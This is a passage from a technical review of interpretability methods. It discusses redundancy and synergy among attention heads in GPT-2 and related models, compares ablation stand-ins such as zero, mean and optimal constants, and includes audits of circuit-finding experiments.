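Gong and colleagues also tested eight other language models, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on copying repeated text. In each they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the method. Removing these ten did more damage than removing random heads in every model, by a factor of 6.70 on average. But one model, with a factor of 22.46, raises that average considerably. A gradient-based method that examines only the intact model also averaged 6.86. The advantage of conditioning is therefore well supported for the name movers in GPT-2 Small but uncertain elsewhere.

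### When redundancy and cooperation cancel

The change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the primary heads, including those among three or more heads. The method measures this sum but not the individual interactions, which may cancel each other out.

Suppose a task succeeds whenever at least two of three heads, A, B and C, are active. While C is active, either A or B is enough, and their interaction is +1. With C ablated, the task succeeds only if both are active, and their interaction is −1. Averaged over the two cases, the interaction is zero, the same as for two heads whose effects add independently.

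Conditional co-ablation can fail here too. If B and C are the primary heads, ablating A doesn't reduce performance before they are ablated, or afterwards, because the task has already failed. A's pair interactions with B and C, +1 each, cancel against the three-way interaction of −2. If only B is primary, the performance drop from ablating A rises from 0 to 1 once B is ablated. Trying smaller primary sets is therefore a sensible check. In GPT-2 Small, results were similar, with an AUC of 0.94 for one name mover and 0.97 for two.

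*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a function of three random bits that is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. Knowing any two bits doesn't help to guess the output. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others are +¼ or −¼ for each pair, and neither kind shows that the function needs all three bits together. The proof covers this function and does not imply that pair scores always fail.

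Their alternative is to record extremes instead of an average. Let $g_i(T)$ be the improvement from restoring head $i$ when the other active heads are those in $T$. They divide its largest value into three parts:

$$U_i = \min_T g_i(T), \qquad R_i = g_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_T g_i(T) - g_i(\emptyset).$$

The unique part $U$ is the least the head adds in any setting. The redundant part $R$ is how far its contribution can fall below what it adds alone, and the synergistic part $S$ is how far its contribution can rise above what it adds alone.

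| Example | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperating pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent pair | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of three heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These parts separate the three pairs that had the same Shapley value, but they miss the redundancy in the last row because a head that adds nothing alone cannot add any less. Aghilar and colleagues also calculate each pair's strongest redundancy and strongest cooperation over all settings of the other heads. This version correctly gives 1 for both.

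### All subsets of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues applied the decomposition to ten heads from the same name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small. They ran all 1,024 combinations of active and ablated heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its mean over altered sentences. The table shows how much five of the heads contribute to the margin.

| Head | Role | Restored alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
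|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Alone, L9H9 and L4H11 add almost nothing to the margin and L10H0 lowers it, but with suitable partners they raise it by up to 0.53, 0.44 and 0.78 respectively. The name movers probably need partners because earlier S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and without that steering they have little basis for choosing the right one.

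"Alone" means that the other nine heads are ablated. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching of single heads would miss these three. That is true when patching one head into a model that lacks the other nine, but ablating one head from the intact model is a different test, and its result could be anywhere between the two extremes.

L9H6 has a strongly negative unique part, so restoring it lowers the margin by 1.21 in some combinations. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as backup behaviour. That is doubtful, since L9H6 is one of the three name movers, and they put the backups in a separate group in their own longer list of heads.

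Among pairs, the strongest cooperation was between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, with an average synergy of 0.383 and redundancy of 0.003. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between the induction head and a head that detects repeated tokens. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and pairs of S-inhibition heads averaged 0.200 and 0.039. These averages don't support Aghilar and colleagues' description of pairs with the same role as mainly redundant.

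A head's profile also depends on which other heads the analysis includes. In a version with 26 heads, the synergy of L9H9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560, and what L8H6 adds alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017.

### A community of thirty heads

If a head's partners are unknown, a researcher can look for them in the model's weights. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated how closely the directions one head writes match the directions another reads, for every pair of heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang kept 1,051 unusually strong links and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

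To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only by using the first block, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. He replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their means, then compared the damage with that from doing the same to five random sets of heads, each matching the chosen set in the number of heads per layer.

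| Heads ablated | Copying lost | Median of the random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11, a previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

L4H11 again seems to matter little when removed alone, although it has the strongest link into the keys of every induction head. Induction heads need information about previous tokens, so other heads in the community presumably supply it when L4H11 is missing. Removing L4H11 together with the other 24 heads causes a loss 57.5 points larger than the sum of the losses from removing L4H11 alone and removing the other 24 without it.

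Wang interprets the excess as a sign of redundancy, but the community also contains the opposite pattern. Ablating the 25 heads alone loses 72.9%, and ablating the five induction heads alone loses 60.8%. These sum to 133.7%, which is 39.0 points more than the 94.7% lost when both groups are ablated together. We would expect this shortfall in the joint loss if the 25 prepare information that the five use, but part of it is unavoidable because little more than 100% can be lost. Adding the losses of all three parts gives 76.2%, only 18.5 points below 94.7%, because the excess of 57.5 points and the shortfall of 39.0 mostly cancel.

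The pattern was even stronger in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the five main induction heads removed 4.7% of copying and ablating their community of 47 heads removed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random sets. The GPT-Neo results do not support the claim. Ablating the community removed 101.3% of copying, but ablating random sets removed 63.5% or 97.1%, depending on how Wang matched them, so almost any large ablation ruins copying in that model.

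Redundancy can also occur between directions in the residual stream, which need not correspond to individual heads. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied directions associated with three styles of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) in the language model Gemma-2. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98%, 86% and 40% of the change in behaviour for the three styles. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run disturbed the next-token predictions less than 7% as much as zeroing the whole layer. The removal affected only one layer and the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from other positions.

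### What the number of subsets rules out

A set of $n$ heads has $2^n$ subsets. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, twenty-six have about 67 million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders. The studies above each use a different method to avoid most of this computation.

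| Study | What it runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 283 ablated versions of the model for 141 candidates and one primary set | The separate interactions within each sum, and any backup that responds only to a different primary set |
| Aghilar and colleagues | All 1,024 subsets of ten heads | Combinations with the model's other 134 heads |
| Wang | Five subsets of one community, with random controls | Nearly all other subsets, including any smaller group that would destroy copying just as well |

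In Gong and colleagues' setting, measuring every pair of a candidate head and a primary head, without higher-order interactions, takes 567 ablated versions of the model. This pairwise approach gave an AUC of 0.927, slightly below the 0.941 from their method, which needs less compute.

Sampling subsets is a particular problem for the decomposition because its unique and synergistic parts depend on extremes. A sample may miss the combination in which a head is least useful, so it can overstate the head's unique part but never understate it. Testing more combinations therefore won't turn a negative unique part positive, apart from measurement noise, but it may make a positive one disappear.

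## How the ablation method itself can mislead

Gong and colleagues set the outputs of GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads to zero, while Aghilar and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads from the same circuit with their averages. The rest of the model processes either replacement like any other activation, so if performance falls, the model may have lost something it needed, or the replacement itself may have caused errors.

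Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may contradict information from other components and so produce a state that never occurred in training.

Suppose a component writes 11, 12 or 16 for three equally common inputs, and later neurons output the distance of this number from 13. The normal outputs are then 2, 1 and 3. The table shows how far four ablations move the outputs from these values.

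| Stand-in | Number inserted | Later output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 13 | 121.67 |
| Mean | 13 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Number from a random input | 11, 12 or 16 | 2, 1 or 3 | 1.33 |
| Best constant | 11 or 15 | 2 | 0.67 |

All four stand-ins remove the same information, because none of them depends on the current input. An error of 0.67 is unavoidable, since one fixed output cannot match three different ones, and any error above that is spoofing. Even the mean does considerable harm here, because the component never normally writes 13.

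### Six stand-ins

Let $A(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the value that replaces $A(x)$ contains no information about $x$, and partial if it may contain some.

| Method | Stand-in for $A(x)$ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Total |
| Mean | The average of $A$ over the task's inputs | Total |
| Resample | $A(x')$, where $x'$ is an independently drawn input | Total |
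| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a version of $x$ without the information the task needs | Partial |
| Counterfactual mean | The average of $A(\pi(x'))$ over the task's inputs | Total |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss | Total |

In the name-copying task, $\pi(x)$ replaces the names with random other names and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This limits spoofing, because the stand-in fits the rest of the input. But many tasks have no such natural pairs, and the altered sentence may still contain useful information about the original. The terms also vary between studies. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani use "resample ablation" for the method labeled counterfactual ablation in the table.

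Score masking also in effect replaces the token's value with $m$, the weighted average of the other values. Because $m$ depends on the current input, masking is what Li and Janson call a partial ablation of the value.

### The best constant

Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. Let $M(x)$ be the full model's prediction and $M_A(x, a)$ its prediction when $a$ replaces the component's activation. Optimal ablation inserts

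$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the full model's. The component's importance is the increase in loss that remains with $a^*$ in place.

No other total ablation can increase the loss less than replacing the component's output with $a^*$, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to the average over the constants it may take, and that average cannot be lower than the loss with $a^*$. If mean ablation increases the loss more than $a^*$ does, the excess must be spoofing, because $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the input than the mean does.

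There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If this search doesn't reach the best constant, they overestimate the component's importance and underestimate the spoofing caused by the other methods.

They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small in the name-copying task.

| Stand-in | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
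|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing and 67% of the damage from inserting the mean comes from the replacement value itself. Zeroing also changes the ranking of components by importance the most. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where a suitable pair exists, but its results are not known to be correct. The correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation therefore shows only that two methods agree, and both could be wrong about the same component.

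The stand-in also affects where a model appears to store facts. Causal tracing, introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, adds random noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one group of activations and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with a fitted constant in GPT-2 XL. The right answer's average probability fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, perhaps because noise leaves some information about the subject.

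Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus shows a much sharper difference between layers, but the experiment has no independent check on whether that difference is right.

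### Can fitted constants do too much?

Li and Janson also ablated everything outside a chosen circuit. For name-copying circuits with 1,000 connections, replacing the ablated activations with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual activations, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using resampled activations.

Li and Janson then looked at circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one on name copying and 42% lower on comparing years. With the other stand-ins, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower on name copying and 70% to 84% lower on comparing years. They conclude that the handmade circuits are nearly as good as possible for their size and that spoofing makes them look worse.

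Another explanation is that the fitted constants help the circuit do something it does not do in the intact model. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate unused mechanisms, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task. Name copying fits that defence poorly, because GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed.

Optimal ablation also assigns zero importance to a component that always writes the same vector, even if the model fails without that vector. The BOS value in π0.5 would presumably score as almost unimportant, because replacing it with the BOS value from another input works about as well. Yet setting it to zero changes the robot's actions considerably.

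Ablating with a fitted constant therefore tests the same thing as value replacement. A researcher still has to zero the component to test whether the model needs any value there at all, and some of the resulting damage may be due to spoofing.

### Best-case and worst-case tests

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, adopts optimal ablation with two changes. It fits each constant to the correct answers instead of the model's original predictions, so a constant can score well by improving the model's performance. It also fits one constant per component in advance, although Li and Janson point out that the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. If two heads are redundant, each head's constant would be fitted while the other head still performs their shared function.

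*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) applies the same best-case idea to pruning, which removes units to make a network smaller. It approximates the loss as a quadratic function of one unit's activation, which gives a formula for the best constant:

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

Here $A_s$ is the unit's activation on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss on that example. The formula gives more weight to examples where the loss is more sensitive to the unit. If the curvature is the same for all examples and the slopes cancel out, $c^*$ is the ordinary mean. Under this approximation, inserting the mean is safest when the model is about equally sensitive to the component on every input.

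Some research applies a much stricter standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides weight matrices into small parts and counts a part as unimportant only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged, even when other unimportant parts are missing too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds an adversarial test, which searches for the combination of partial removals that increases the error most.

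Optimal ablation counts a component as unimportant if at least one replacement for it is harmless, while the stricter standard requires every permitted removal to be harmless. If we applied both to value vectors, a sink value that the model needs only as a constant would count as unimportant under optimal ablation but important under the stricter standard.

### The case for zeroing

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang defend zeroing as a deliberate test of complete removal. They study attention heads that become active when further training teaches a language model to reason step by step, and want to know how switching off a whole group of these heads affects the model's test scores. Mean ablation needs a reference set that resembles the inputs, and they argue that such a set is hard to construct for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length, meaning and stage of reasoning.

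They tried mean ablation in a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replacing the outputs of five reasoning heads with their means lowered the score on AMC, a set of school competition problems, from about 60 to about 50. Doing the same to five heads from the original model's circuit had about the same effect. They concluded that mean ablation barely distinguishes between the two groups and chose zeroing for the main experiments.

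But the two groups may matter equally, and a researcher who chooses a stand-in because it separates them risks building the expected result into the method. Zeroing did separate the groups on AMC in the same model, but in an unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the heads from the original model's circuit.

Zeroing a third group, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the smaller model's scores on all four tests to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding group raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 50.0. A collapse on every test looks like a general breakdown, which spoofing could cause as easily as the loss of something useful. The results support Park and colleagues' claim that the smaller model cannot work with these heads zeroed, but give little indication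 of what the heads do.

### An edit in the wrong place

An ablation can mislead, whatever replacement value it uses, if it edits the wrong activations. In October 2026, Huang audited an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 Small and found that it zeroed a slice of the attention layer's final output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by that point, so the slice did not correspond to a single head.

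Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference, (5, −1). The correct way to remove the first head is to set its output to 0 before the projection, which gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first coordinate after the projection instead gives (0, −1), which removes part of each head's contribution and keeps the rest.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model sees four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then produce the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The correlation between the faulty and corrected results was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared none.

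The faulty program runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking, so only a direct check reveals the problem. Huang's tests confirm that the edit zeroes the chosen head's slice and leaves every other slice unchanged, and that removing the edit restores the original output.

Similar tests work for edits that separate a token's two roles. After value zeroing, the attention weights in the edited head must be exactly unchanged. After score masking, the other weights must keep their ratios to one another and sum to one. If several heads share the same keys and values, the researcher must also check that an edit meant for one head does not change the others.

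### Accuracy, controls and fresh examples

Accuracy can hide the effect of a correct edit. GPT-2 Small solved 99.5% of the copying problems and none of the simple additions that Huang used as a comparison task, so its accuracy on addition could not fall. When copying, it gave the correct word an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablation could lower that probability substantially without changing the model's top choice, leaving accuracy the same.

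Choosing the heads with the largest effects also favours those that looked important by chance. Huang therefore chose the top five heads on 100 examples and measured their effects on 100 other examples. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. Effects are falls in log-probability, averaged over the five heads in each set.

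| | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five heads, new examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, average | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Heads from the same layers, average | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Top five: effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads: the same difference | 0.011 | 0.023 |

None of the control sets for GPT-2 Small matched the top five, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the effect is clearly real. It is much less certain that the effect is specific to copying. In GPT-2 Small, the difference of 0.139 was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 in a repeat with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). Only DistilGPT2 gave a clear result (p = 0.001).

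The figures imply that ablating the top five heads of GPT-2 Small also lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. They may do general work that many tasks need. But addition is a poor comparison, because even before ablation the model gives the right answer an average probability of only about 0.06%, and a change in such a small number may mean little. A second task that the model can do would be a better test.

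Huang ablated each head separately and averaged the effects, so the audit cannot detect redundancy between heads. The audit also used only zero ablation, one split of the data into halves, and two closely related models.

Experiments on sinks need the same design, with tokens in place of heads. Researchers should make the same edit to other tokens that match the sink in type, position and total share of attention. The choice of control matters a great deal. In π0.5, replacing the values of two interior tokens did far more damage than replacing those of the supposed sinks, and the results for the supposed sinks varied with the source of the replacement values. Choosing the sinks on one set of inputs and editing them on another would guard against picking tokens that looked like sinks only by chance.

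### Do the conclusions survive a different stand-in?

Li and Subramani examined whether circuits are specific to one task or just contain parts that every task needs. They used five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, name copying and school science questions.

1. They scored every unit of the model on 1,000 examples with a fast approximation to activation patching, and kept the top 10% for each example.
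2. They defined the task's circuit as the units that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.
3. They set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.
4. They did the same to a random set of units outside the circuit, intended to match it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks.
5. They also zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks and measured the damage to this one.

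Every experiment was run with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and with two kinds of unit, either whole heads and MLP blocks or single MLP neurons. The experiments were then repeated with mean ablation. In the table, consistency is the median share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit. Necessity is the accuracy lost beyond the loss in the random control, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when the circuits of other tasks are.

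| Units and scoring method | Consistency | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. If we measured only necessity, both kinds would seem to be successful explanations.

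These conclusions hold whether ablation replaces activations with zeros or with means. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks with both scoring methods. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Individual results changed more; in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity gap of the EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

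This is compatible with Li and Janson's finding that the stand-in causes most of the damage from zeroing. They measured the loss from removing single components, while Li and Subramani removed many units at once and measured accuracy, which can't fall much further once a model has failed. Comparing two sets of units under the same stand-in may also cancel some of the spoofing. The choice of stand-in therefore probably matters most when researchers interpret the size of one component's effect, as in studies of a single sink.

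The random control also has a weakness when a circuit contains most of a model's MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The necessity score therefore compares removing a circuit with many MLP blocks to removing a random set with few or none. The comparison between tasks is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this control.

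In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends 7.9 times as strongly to the first token as to the body of the prompt, so every task may rely partly on an attention sink. However, zeroing a whole head cannot show whether the sink itself matters.
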